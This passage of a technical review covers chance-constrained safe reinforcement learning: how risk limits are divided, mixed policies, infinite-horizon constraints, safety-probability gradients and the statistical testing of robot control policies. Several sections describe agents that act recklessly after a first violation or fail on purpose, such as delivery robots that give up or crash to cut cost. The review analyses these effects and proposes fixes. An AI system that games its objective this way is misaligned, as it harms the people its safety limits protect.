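An older shortcut avoids the flag by using Boole's inequality, the general rule behind P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. The designer divides δ among the steps. If the agent keeps the probability of a violation at each step within that step's share, the probability of any violation during the episode is at most δ.

The result depends on how the designer divides δ. With δ = 0.10, an equal division allows a 5% risk at each of the two junctions, so the robot can dash half the time at the first and a quarter of the time at the second, which earns 4 points. Giving the entire 10% to the first junction earns 5 points, because a dash there brings more reward per unit of risk.

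*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how Ono and colleagues, in their 2015 work on space robots, avoided a fixed division by limiting only the sum, which is the constraint E[N] ≤ δ. Dynamic programming can handle this constraint directly with a penalty λ for every violation, and it finds the better division by itself. The resulting policy still earns 5 points instead of 5.2, because the penalty also applies to violations in episodes that have already failed.

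*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* measures this loss in a simulation where a robot moves at constant speed for 20 steps. The robot's cost is lowest near the centre of the map, but the centre is unsafe. When the robot had to stay safe in 60% of runs, Ono and colleagues' method produced a policy with a cost of 5,822, compared with 4,122 for the method with the flag.

A required safety of 10% is far too low for any real use, but it shows where the older method's excess cost comes from. That method gave a cost of 4,113. Calculating the failure probability exactly instead of adding up the risk at each step, while still penalizing every violation, reduced the cost to 3,330. Penalizing only the first violation reduced it further, to 1,522. So less than a third of the excess came from overestimating the risk, and the rest came from choosing the wrong kind of policy.

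Sometimes the shortcut finds no policy even though one exists. In a fishing example from the same paper, the fish stock had to stay above a minimum for 100 time steps with a probability of 75%. This was possible, but the shortcut found no policy that achieved it because Boole's inequality overestimates the risk of failure.

The shortcut does much better when δ is small and some policy is almost perfectly safe, because the sum and the true failure probability are then both close to zero. Many safety-critical tasks meet these conditions. But adding the flag at most doubles the number of states, so there is little reason to accept even a small loss when the environment is known.

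### Tossing a coin in every state

Shen and colleagues also arrive at a policy that randomizes between two options, but their flipping-based policy does so at every step. In each state, the robot tosses a weighted coin to choose between two candidate actions. Both the actions and the weight depend on the state.

Their constraint also requires a high enough probability of staying safe for a fixed number of further steps from every safe state, at any time, rather than limiting the risk of a whole episode. This window moves with the robot, so the limit applies anew in each state, and the policy balances risk against reward there.

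A limit on the chance of a violation in each rolling window can be much looser than the same limit on the whole episode. If a delivery robot has a 5% chance of a violation in every ten steps, independently of the past, it meets a 5% limit on ten-step windows but fails in 99.8% of its 1,200-step deliveries.

The window constraint can also be stricter than a limit on the failure rate of the whole episode. Suppose the robot runs into black ice on 1% of deliveries, and then has a 50% chance of skidding into someone whatever it does. That adds only 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate of the whole episode. But the robot is still in a safe state when it reaches the ice, and its risk from there is 50%, so no policy satisfies the window constraint.

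Shen and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is sufficient when the constraint allows no risk. Both candidate actions then have to be perfectly safe, so the robot can always take the better one. The same reasoning applies to a whole episode with δ = 0, where both policies in a mixture would have to be perfectly safe.

In one simulation, an agent had to reach a goal beyond several dangerous regions and was allowed to enter one in at most 17% of runs. A deterministic policy had to go around the regions and earned 0.87 on average. The flipping-based policy sometimes cut between them, otherwise took a more cautious detour, and earned 1.83 at the same failure rate. The advantage disappeared once the limit reached about 22%, because the deterministic policy could then cut between the regions every time without exceeding it.

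For larger problems, Shen and colleagues train several policies at different risk levels and compute the best mix of two. Their algorithm then chooses between the two at every step by tossing a coin with a fixed weight, which is not equivalent to choosing once per episode. In the earlier example of two unsafe shortcuts, a robot that tosses a fair coin once and takes both shortcuts or neither fails in half its episodes. If it tosses separately for each shortcut, it fails in three quarters of them. To get the failure rate computed for the mixture, a designer should therefore toss once, at the start of each episode.

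### An objection to the coin toss

The mixture of A and B sends one delivery in 16 through the market square, where a violation is five times as likely as on the road. The robot could take the road every time, so the designer is deliberately exposing some deliveries to more risk for an average gain of 0.0625 points. Someone hurt in the square could reasonably resent that the route was chosen at random.

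One reply is that every delivery has the same 5% chance of failing before the toss, which is what the designer promised. People in the square would also face the same risk if a designer sent every sixteenth delivery through it on a fixed schedule, so the toss is not really the source of the unevenness.

This is a reasonable defence for a fleet that makes thousands of similar deliveries. It is much weaker for a single mission, because the operator knows the result of the toss before the robot sets off. If the toss came up A, that run has a 20% chance of failing. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* acknowledges that its policies may be controversial in many applications, since the constraint applies only to averages over endless repetitions of the same task.

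A designer who rejects the toss can require each policy to satisfy δ by itself. With A, B and C, this yields 9 points instead of 9.0625, so the simpler rule is clearly preferable. At the two junctions with δ = 0.05, it lowers the reward from 3.6 to 2, which makes the choice harder.

### Tasks without a last step

The recursion starts from the last step, but some systems have to run indefinitely. Cordiano and colleagues require the system to stay safe forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is impossible if the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive level, because a violation is then certain eventually. It is possible if the chance that the first violation happens at step $t$ shrinks fast enough as $t$ grows. If that chance is 1% at the first step and halves at each later one, the total never exceeds 2%. A system that settles well inside its safe region can meet this condition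 if the disturbances also fade.

Without a last step at which to give the bonus, the agent instead receives a penalty of λ at the first violation. Rewards must be discounted to keep their total finite, but the risk must stay undiscounted, so the same λ weighs more heavily against reward as time passes. Cordiano and colleagues add the current discount weight to the state so that a single policy works at every step.

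They find λ by gradual adjustment. If $p_k$ is the failure probability of the best policy at the current price $\lambda_k$, the next price is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha_k\,(p_k - \delta)\big),$$

where the step sizes $\alpha_k$ shrink over time. The price rises while the policy fails too often and falls while it is safer than necessary.

Cordiano and colleagues claim that this procedure converges to a single deterministic policy that is both optimal and safe enough, without mixing. Their proof assumes that the failure probabilities $p_k$ converge, but in the A/B/C example they would not. When the penalty on failure is below 6.25, the best policy is A, which fails too often, so the penalty rises. When it is above 6.25, the best policy is B, which is safer than necessary, so the penalty falls. The penalty converges to 6.25, but the policy keeps switching between A and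 B. The two tie at 6.25, but A breaks the limit and B earns less than the mixture. The claim is more plausible for systems with continuous controls, where a small change in the penalty may change the policy only slightly.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle, with collisions allowed in at most 10% of runs. A neural network estimated the values, because the robot's position and steering angle vary continuously. From one starting point, the robot hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. A standard method that replans at every step hit it in 17% and did worse on the objective being minimized. It also took about 3 seconds per decision, compared with 0.01 seconds for the tested method.

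The failure rate was within the 10% limit for 168 of 185 starting points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and above 20% for six, with a worst case of about 71%. Each run lasted only 30 steps, so the failure rates over unlimited time could be higher. Cordiano and colleagues attribute the rates above 10% to approximation errors or too few training samples near the obstacle. Even when the environment is known, a designer who relies on a grid or a neural network has to simulate the finished policy to find out how often it fails.

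## What a policy does after the first violation

In the two-junction example, the best policy under the chance constraint had the robot wait at the second signal after a safe first crossing, but dash if it had already hit someone. Most designers would want the opposite. The constraint limits only the probability that an episode contains any violation, so after the first one, further violations in that episode don't count against the policy.

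### Recklessness after a failure

After the first violation, the episode counts towards P(N ≥ 1) and further violations don't change that, so the agent takes whichever actions earn the most reward, safe or not.

Other objectives lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot has hit someone at the first junction. At the second, waiting earns 1 point, while dashing earns 3 points but has a 20% chance of causing another violation. Under an expected-cost constraint, let μ be the reward penalty for each violation.

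| Objective | Value of waiting | Value of dashing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 1 | 3 | dash |
| Expected-cost constraint | 1 | 3 − 0.2μ | wait if μ is above 10 |
| Gated score | 0 | 0 | either |

With a penalty for every violation, the robot has the same reason to be careful after the collision as before it. Under the gated score, which also sets no limit on the failure rate, the collision has already reduced the episode's score to zero. Neither caution nor recklessness can change that score, so the robot's choice may depend on an arbitrary detail such as how the algorithm breaks ties.

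*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* demonstrates reckless behavior after a first violation in a version of its 20-step robot simulation where the robot has to stay out of a restricted area in 90% of runs. One policy was penalized only for the first violation, and another for every unsafe step. Both met the 90% target. After entering the restricted area, the robot with the repeated penalty tended to leave as fast as possible, while the robot with the single penalty carried on through it. Carrying on lowered the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260, or about 4%.

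In the paper's fishery example, a fish stock that falls below 13 units has almost no chance of recovering, even if all fishing stops. When the policy is penalized only once for letting the stock fall that low, it responds to a high risk of collapse by trying to catch whatever fish remain. Its average catch was 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 when the penalty applied at every step below that level.

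But the repeated penalty led the policy to learn to protect the stock for most of the 100 steps, then crash it near the end. A collapse at step 50 causes 51 violations, while a collapse at step 100 causes only one. An expected-cost constraint therefore discourages long violations but does little to discourage late failures.

A penalty per violation can favour the policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, and another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. They average 0.3 and 0.2 violations per episode, so if their rewards are equal, the penalty always favours the second policy, which fails twice as often.

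More training will not remove the recklessness. According to the paper, a reinforcement learning agent may break rules early in training because it overvalues short-term reward, but it stops doing so as it learns the best policy. Under a chance constraint, however, the best policy may itself require violations. In tasks without a last step, the recklessness could last indefinitely, because Cordiano and colleagues also penalise only the first violation.

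### Failing on purpose

An agent may also have a reason to cause the first violation deliberately. If failed episodes cost less than successful ones, it can save money by failing as often as the constraint allows.

Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task in which the agent has two actions. One carries no penalty and always ends in an unsafe state. The other carries a penalty of 1 and ends in a safe state half the time. The designer requires a safe outcome in at least 25% of episodes, so δ is 0.75.

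If the agent takes the costly action with probability $q$, its expected cost is $q$ and its probability of safety is $q/2$. The requirement $q/2 \ge 0.25$ means that $q$ must be at least 0.5, so $q = 0.5$ minimizes expected cost. The unique best policy therefore takes the free action, which always fails, half the time, even though always taking the costly action would double the share of safe episodes.

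A required safety of 25% is unrealistically low, but stricter requirements create the same incentive. Suppose the costly action is safe 98% of the time and the designer requires 95%. The agent then takes the costly action in 96.9% of episodes and fails on purpose in the other 3.1%, so more than half of its failures are deliberate. In their 2024 paper on linear programming, Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour "hedonistic" and suggest that a different definition of safety might help.

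### Counting only the cost of safe runs

In the 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues change the objective instead. They argue that how much battery power a quadcopter used before it crashed doesn't matter, so the agent should minimise cost only over the runs that stay safe.

Setting the cost of every unsafe run to zero gives the agent a new reason to fail. Suppose a robot's delivery costs 10 in normal traffic and 40 in heavy traffic, which it meets on 30% of its runs. At least 60% of runs must be safe. If every run is safe, the average cost is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19. If the robot crashes on purpose whenever it meets heavy traffic, those runs count as zero and the average falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot still meets the safety requirement because 70% of its runs are safe.

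The gated score does not have this problem if rewards are positive, because zero is then the worst possible score, whereas with costs zero is the best.

Schmid and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each run a weight $a$ between 0 and 1, which the algorithm chooses together with the policy. If $K$ is the run's total operating cost, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}[a K] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[a \cdot \mathbf{1}[N=0]\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

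Setting $a = 1$ for every run recovers the standard problem. Otherwise, the algorithm can leave a run out of the cost, but that run then cannot count towards the required share of safe runs. For any policy, the best weights select just enough of the lowest-cost safe runs to make up that share.

In the traffic example, the algorithm gives every heavy-traffic run a weight of 0, whether or not the robot crashes. The remaining runs need a total weight of only 60%, so the weighted cost is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and crashing can no longer reduce it.

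Let λ now be the reward for including a safe run. Including one also incurs a penalty of $K$, so the best rule is to include it if $K$ is below λ. Including an unsafe run brings no reward, so the algorithm leaves it out.

To apply this rule at the end of a run, the algorithm needs to know whether the run was safe and how much it cost. It can get the total cost by keeping a running record $k_t$ in the state, which starts at zero and grows by the cost of each step:

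$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \text{cost of step } t.$$

Past spending matters here because the agent's next actions affect whether it will count, whereas in an ordinary planning problem it doesn't affect the choice between actions. Adding the record to the state and a final decision about whether to include the run turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm can then solve it backwards for each λ and find the right λ by bisection.

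The record adds many more states to the problem than the safe-so-far flag does. Schmid and colleagues divided the cost into 225 levels, which turned their map of 2,500 squares into a problem with 562,500 states. Solving it took 80 to 110 seconds for each λ.

For the one-step task, the new objective gives the following results:

| Chance of the costly action | Safe episodes | Cost of all episodes | Weighted cost |
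|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Every safe episode has a cost of 1, and the safe episodes that count must have a total weight of 25%, so the weighted cost is always 0.25. The policy that is safe half the time now scores the same as the one that is safe a quarter of the time. The new objective therefore allows a policy to be safer but does not require it.

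To get the safest policy, the designer must run a second optimisation that maximises safety among the tied solutions. Ties may rarely matter in practice, since Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ones in their larger simulations.

### Delivery robots that give up

Schmid and colleagues compared the standard and new objectives on a simulated delivery robot. At each of 15 steps, the robot chooses a speed and a direction, and random disturbances push it off course. In at least 60% of runs, it has to reach a target without entering an unsafe area, while using as little drive effort as possible.

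In the main illustration, successful deliveries had an average cost of 21.8 under the standard objective and 19.7 under the new one, over 1,000 simulations. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery and otherwise took a long, safe route, while the new policy took shorter, riskier routes.

They also tested four named maps, whose results do not include the two averages above. On each map, they computed a policy for each objective by dynamic programming (DP) and trained a third policy for the new objective by reinforcement learning (RL). The average costs were as follows:

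| Map | Safe runs: standard, DP | Safe runs: new, DP | Safe runs: new, RL | Failed runs: standard, DP | Failed runs: new, DP | Failed runs: new, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 7.77 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 11.67 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.26 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.28 |

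The failed runs are the clearest evidence of deliberate failure. Under the standard objective, their average cost was below 1, although a single step at full speed incurs a cost of 3. In most of these runs, the robot stayed near its starting point.

Compared with the standard objective, the new objective lowered the cost of safe runs on all four maps under dynamic programming, by 24% on Balls, 12% on Simple-Slit, 5% on Zigzag and less than 1% on Simple. With reinforcement learning, it lowered the cost only on Simple and raised it on the other three maps. On Simple-Slit, the trained robot never learned to use the short cut through the slit, which Schmid and colleagues take as a sign that training had settled on a locally optimal policy.

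The policies differed in safety, which makes the smaller differences in cost hard to interpret. The average costs of safe, failed and all runs imply that 56% to 66% of runs were safe, depending on the map and method. On Zigzag, the new DP policy was safe in about 57% of runs and the standard policy in about 62%, so some of the 5% saving may come from taking more risk. The RL policies were safe in 63% to 66% of runs, which may explain part of their higher cost.

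The standard objective also makes poor use of the risk that the designer allows. Schmid and colleagues found on the slit map that lowering the required safety did not make successful deliveries any cheaper. It only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed at the start. Under the new objective, a lower reward for safety did change the route:

| Reward λ for a safe run | Safe runs (%) | Average cost of a safe run |
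|---|---|---|
| 14 | 46 | 12.41 |
| 16 | 47 | 12.63 |
| 18 | 64 | 14.61 |
| 20 | 96 | 16.99 |

At λ = 14, the robot took the short cut through the slit. At λ = 20, it went around the unsafe area.

Whether the new policies are an improvement depends on what happens in a failed run. In these simulations, a run also counts as unsafe if the robot does not reach its target in time. A robot that stays at the start fails to deliver its parcel but hits no one. Under the new objective, failures come mainly from risky manoeuvres along the edge of an unsafe area. If that area were a crowd, the new policy could replace missed deliveries with collisions. A designer who cares more about collisions should apply δ only to them and treat a missed delivery as a low task score.

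### Ending the episode at the first violation

The simplest way to keep an agent from acting recklessly after its first violation is to end the episode there. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, study tasks in which the agent can never leave an unsafe state. They note that the agent needs an extra record of past violations only if it can continue after entering an unsafe state.

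At the two junctions, ending the run after a collision lowers the best policy's expected reward from 5.2 to 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 points. This seems a small loss in exchange for preventing a second collision.

But ending the episode does not remove the incentive to fail on purpose. In the delivery simulations, entering an unsafe area also ended the run, and the standard policy still gave up. Ending the episode can even make failure more attractive. If each step subtracts 1 point and 300 steps remain, the robot avoids a loss of 300 points by crashing, so the penalty for failing has to be larger than 300. If each step earns reward instead, the robot loses the remaining reward by crashing, which discourages failure.

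The real system must also be able to stop safely. A delivery robot that switches off in a cycle lane still blocks cyclists, and an aircraft cannot simply stop in flight. A robot trained only on runs that end at the first collision may also behave unpredictably after a real collision.

Giving up can also be the right choice if it is harmless. In an example from Omidi and colleagues, an agent can wait safely forever or try to reach a goal. If each attempt has a 9% chance of reaching the goal and a 1% chance of ending in an unsafe state, an agent that keeps trying until one of these happens ends in an unsafe state in 10% of runs. Trying less often delays the outcome but doesn't change this probability.

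If the designer allows failure in at most 9% of runs, an agent that uses the same probabilities at every step must therefore never try. An agent that instead tosses a weighted coin once can keep trying in 90% of runs and wait forever in the other 10%. It reaches the goal in 81% of runs and fails in 9%.

### What happens to runs that no longer count

Counting only safe runs removes the reward for failing, but it does not guide the agent's behavior after a failure. A failed run has a weight of 0, so nothing the agent does next affects the objective. Stopping and causing further harm therefore score the same, as they do under the gated score. This problem could not arise in Schmid and colleagues' simulations, because the robot could not continue after entering an unsafe area.

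A safe run whose cost has become too high can also have a weight of 0. In the traffic example, the robot gains nothing in heavy traffic by either crashing or avoiding a crash. The second optimisation, which chooses the safest of the tied policies, is therefore important for such runs. It cannot help runs that have already failed, because they are unsafe whatever the robot does next.

This remedy also assumes that the cost of a failed run does not matter. That is reasonable for battery use when a quadcopter has crashed, but not if the operator still has to pay for repairs or the energy used.

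### Adding an expected-cost limit

A designer can keep the chance constraint and also require $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$. Every violation then counts toward the limit $d$, including those after the first. The limit must be above $\delta$, or the chance constraint would be redundant.

The designer can also limit only the violations after the first. The safe-so-far flag $b_t$ is 0 once an episode has failed, so the expected number of later violations is

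$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}(1-b_t)\,c_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}[N] - P(N \ge 1).$$

This is another sum over steps, so the methods for constrained Markov decision processes still apply, although the algorithm must find two Lagrange multipliers instead of one.

In the two-junction example, the reckless policy hits someone at the first junction in 10% of episodes and then has a 20% chance of another violation, so it averages 0.02 later violations per episode. If the designer allows only 0.01, the robot can dash in half of the episodes that have already failed, and its reward falls from 5.2 to 5.1. If the designer allows none, the robot always waits at the second junction and earns 5 points.

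However, neither limit removes the incentive to fail on purpose. In the one-step task, an episode has at most one violation, so the expected number of violations equals the failure probability, and the agent can still take the free action half the time. Longer tasks such as the fishery have a similar weakness, since a deliberate collapse at the last step adds only one violation.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

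An expected-cost limit fits reversible harm best. If a building becomes too warm, the controller should bring the temperature back into the comfortable range as soon as it can, even though the day already counts as a failure. Ending the episode would make little sense, because people are still in the building. The owner also pays for energy on uncomfortable days, so the objective should include that cost.

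Counting only safe runs suits harm that is irreversible and ends the task, such as a plane crash, because there is no later behaviour to control. The remaining danger is that the objective could favour crashing, which excluding failed runs prevents. The failure probability still needs a strict limit, because a policy may score better on its safe flights by taking more risk.

According to *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, the standard chance-constrained problem suits tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters after the first violation. Daily deliveries meet the first condition but not the second, because a robot that has injured one person can still injure another. The robot should therefore stop after a collision if it can do so safely. If it has to keep moving, for example to clear a road, the designer should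 limit further violations as well as the share of failed deliveries.

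## Learning a policy from sampled episodes

Designers rarely know the probability of every outcome. For example, nobody can write down the chance that a pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot at each point on its route. So the robot, or a simulation of it, has to make deliveries, and the learning algorithm has to improve the policy from what happened during them.

### The gradient of the safety probability

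Most methods for learning a policy from sampled episodes use a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The algorithm changes θ in small steps, each along the gradient, which is the direction that raises its objective fastest. Under a chance constraint, the algorithm needs the gradient of the safety probability, P(N = 0).

The probability of a particular episode τ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

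$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Adding up the probabilities of all safe episodes gives P(N = 0), so its gradient is the sum of $\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$ over those episodes. By the chain rule, $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. Therefore

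$$\nabla P(N=0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[N=0]\,\sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues. The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so the algorithm can estimate it from sampled episodes without knowing the environment's probabilities. Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of change in θ that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The indicator in front is zero for failed episodes, so only safe episodes contribute these terms.

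A single junction is enough to check the formula. If the robot dashes with probability $q$ and 10% of dashes hit someone, then P(N = 0) = 1 − 0.1q, and the gradient with respect to $q$ is −0.1. At $q = 0.5$, the derivative of the log-probability is 2 for a dash and −2 for a wait. On average, 100 runs contain 45 safe dashes, 5 failed dashes and 50 waits, so the estimate is (45 × 2 − 50 × 2) / 100 = −0.1, which matches the exact gradient.

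The gradient of expected reward has a similar form, but it weights each action by the reward from that step onward. The safety gradient weights each action by whether the whole episode was safe, which also depends on earlier steps.

### Crediting single actions

SPG-REINFORCE, the simpler of Chen and colleagues' two estimators, applies this formula to one episode at a time. An episode moves the policy towards safety only if every step in it was safe. A delivery with its only collision at step 1,190 therefore contributes nothing to this safety update, even though the robot made more than a thousand safe decisions before the collision.

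SPG-Actor-Critic gives each action its own weight:

$$\nabla P(N=0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} b_t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $b_t$ is the safe-so-far flag, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that step $t$ and all later steps are safe. A second model, the critic, estimates $Q$. The two formulas agree because the expected value of the safe-episode indicator, given the flag, state and action, is $b_t\,Q(s_t,a_t)$. With this version, a failed episode still helps train the actions up to its first violation.

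The critic also reduces the variance of each estimate. At the single junction, SPG-REINFORCE gives a dash a weight of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the weight has a variance of 0.09. An exact critic gives every dash a weight of 0.9, which keeps the same average with no variance.

Chen and colleagues prove that using the critic lowers the variance of the sum of the weights, but their theorem leaves out the log-probability terms. They offer only an intuition that the full estimate also varies less. The reduction holds for the full term at any single step, because replacing a random weight with its average for that situation cannot raise the variance. But the terms for different steps can be correlated, so the variance of their sum may not fall. A real critic also makes errors, which can push the gradient in the wrong direction.

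### Adjusting the price during training

The algorithm also has to find λ, the bonus for a safe episode. Chen and colleagues' Safe Primal-Dual algorithm alternates between moving θ along the reward gradient plus λ times the safety gradient and adjusting λ. It adjusts λ as Cordiano and colleagues do, but uses whether one sampled episode failed instead of the computed failure probability. With δ = 0.05 and a small step size η, a failed episode raises λ by 0.95η and a safe one lowers it by 0.05η. These changes cancel out when one episode in 20 fails, which is the limit the designer set.

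Chen and colleagues prove that, averaged over a long training run, the policies are safe in at least a fraction 1 − δ of episodes and earn nearly the best possible reward. The proof requires the algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for the current λ before changing λ. In the experiments, the algorithm instead took a single gradient step between changes to λ.

The guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies, so the last one may fail too often. For example, with the three delivery policies, the algorithm would keep switching between A and B. A designer could save the policies and draw one at random for each delivery, which is again a mixed policy.

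λ can also swing widely because the policy takes time to respond to it. If the policy starts out unsafe, λ keeps growing while the policy catches up. It is then far too high, so the policy becomes overcautious until λ has slowly come down.

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a feedback control problem, like heating a room with a thermostat. The usual update makes λ depend on the sum of all past errors. Under a strict limit, this sum can rise much faster than it falls. With δ = 0.001, one update in which every episode fails adds 0.999 to the sum, and removing that amount takes 999 updates with no failures.

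Their method combines the past errors with the current one. Let Δ be the estimated failure probability minus δ, and let $I$ be the running sum. Then

$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + K_S\,\Delta), \qquad \lambda = \max(0,\, K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I),$$

where $K_P$ and $K_I$ are fixed positive numbers. The current error makes λ react at once, and the sum keeps it high enough once the error has gone. The switch $K_S$ is 0 while Δ is large, a fraction when Δ is moderate and 1 when Δ is small. It stops the sum from building up during the early, very unsafe stage of training.

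Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that tries to follow another car closely. The simulated car had to keep a minimum distance throughout 40 steps with a probability of 90% in one test and 99.9% in another. They report that the method met the constraint and earned the highest reward, while a fixed penalty or an ordinary Lagrange multiplier led to oscillation, violations or excessive caution. They ran the fixed penalty at two strengths and the ordinary multiplier at one main setting, so more tuning might have narrowed the difference in performance.

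Their method also needs a model of the car's motion. At every update, it simulates 4,096 episodes and computes the safety gradient by differentiating through the model, replacing each step's safe-or-unsafe indicator with a smooth curve. Even 4,096 episodes give a poor estimate of Δ when the limit is strict. At a failure rate of 0.001, they contain about four failures, give or take two, so the error in Δ is about half as large as δ.

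### When almost every episode fails

The safe-episode indicator provides little information to an agent that is still bad at its task. If the delivery robot has a 1-in-174 chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps, only 0.1% of its 1,200-step deliveries are safe. The chance that a batch of 100 deliveries contains no safe one is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In such a batch, SPG-REINFORCE gives every action a weight of zero, so the agent learns nothing about how to become safer.

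Until a safe episode is sampled, raising λ doesn't help because the safety term it multiplies is zero. Only the reward changes the policy, while λ grows with every failed episode. When the first safe episode appears, after about 1,000 attempts, the algorithm takes a very large step based on that episode alone.

A common refinement is to subtract a baseline, such as the average share of safe episodes, from the indicator. Mestres and colleagues include one in their general version of the gradient. The update then makes the actions taken in failed episodes less likely. But if every episode in a batch fails, they all get the same weight, so the update cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones.

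The critic helps more, because it can learn from safe stretches late in failed episodes. But when 0.1% of episodes are safe, the weight $b_t\,Q(s_t,a_t)$ averages 0.001 at every step, so small errors in the critic can easily hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

The number of violations can be used to rank failed episodes. A delivery with 19 collisions and one with 78 both fail, but training on the count favours the first. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, train on the count for this reason, even though their requirement limits the share of failed episodes. This ability to rank failures is the strongest practical argument for expected-cost training, and it is consistent with Mestres and colleagues' finding that training on the safe-episode indicator tended to stall.

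The count can still lead the agent to learn the wrong policy, as when it favours A over B. A designer could train on the count until a reasonable share of episodes is safe, then switch to the indicator, which favours B.

### Checking the finished policy

A designer who trains on the count can still hold the finished policy to the chance constraint by testing it. The designer freezes the policy and runs $n$ fresh episodes. If the true failure rate were δ, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-\delta)^n$. Once this chance is 5% or less, a clean test supports a failure rate below δ at 95% confidence. The required number of episodes is therefore

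$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)}.$$

| Failure rate to support | Episodes needed, all safe |
|---|---|
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.001% | 299,572 |

The last row is for a limit of one run in 100,000, which might be suitable for touching a person. At 20 deliveries a day, the test would take one robot 41 years. Running it in a simulator is much faster, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

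A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the 1% limit, completes 299 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would have to fail in no more than about one episode in 5,800. A longer test can allow some failures. One failure in 473 episodes or two in 628 also support a rate below 1%, provided the designer fixes the length of the test in advance.

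Trying several policies and keeping whichever passes weakens the evidence. If 20 policies each fail in 1% of episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 299-episode test. The designer should choose a policy first, then test it on new episodes.

Belzner and Wirsing use a Bayesian version of the test that initially treats every safety rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ safe and $v$ failed episodes, the safety rate has a Beta($s+1$, $v+1$) distribution, and their confidence is the share of that distribution above the required rate. With no failures, this confidence is $1-(1-\delta)^{s+1}$, so 298 safe episodes are enough for a 1% limit. They also use this confidence during training, shifting weight from avoiding violations to reward as confidence rises.

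The procedure runs episodes until the confidence is high enough to accept or reject the policy, but this rule can stop too early when the safety limit is strict. If the required safety rate is 99%, the starting belief puts 99% of its weight on rates below the requirement, and one safe episode lowers that weight only to 98%. If the designer asks for 95% confidence, the procedure as written therefore rejects even a perfect policy after its first episode. Requiring a minimum number of episodes would fix this.

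### Limiting failures during training

A test of the finished policy does nothing about violations during training, which matter if the robot learns on a real street. Mestres and colleagues try to keep every policy along the way within the constraint. Let $F(\theta)$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, such as P(N ≥ 1) − δ, which is negative when the policy is safe enough. If $g$ is the reward gradient, their algorithm, robust safe gradient flow, chooses the direction $\xi$ that is closest to $g$ among those that satisfy

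$$\alpha F(\theta) + \nabla F(\theta)^{\top} \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The algorithm then moves θ by $h\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. Each update can use up only part of the remaining distance to the limit if the policy is within it, and must reduce the excess if the policy is over it. The last term on the left leaves a margin in case F curves upward. The positive constants α and β set how cautious the updates are, and the designer does not have to tune a penalty.

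Mestres and colleagues bound the excess after $t$ updates. For a constant step size, the bound is

$$F(\theta_t) \le (1-\alpha h)^t\,F(\theta_0) + \big(1-(1-\alpha h)^t\big)\,\bar c,$$

where $\bar c$ covers the sampling error and any bias in the estimates. If the first policy meets the constraint, no later one exceeds it by more than $\bar c$. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess fades. With αh = 0.01, about 37% of it remains after 100 updates.

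The bound holds with high probability if each update uses enough episodes. For δ = 0.05, 1,000 updates, 95% confidence overall and a sampling error of 0.01, one of the theorem's two conditions alone requires about 200,000 episodes per update. The other requires more episodes the more parameters the policy has, and a neural network has many.

The bound also limits only the failure rate, so the number of failures can still grow with the number of episodes. The algorithm would need 200,000 episodes for every update, and at a 5% failure rate 10,000 of them would fail, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

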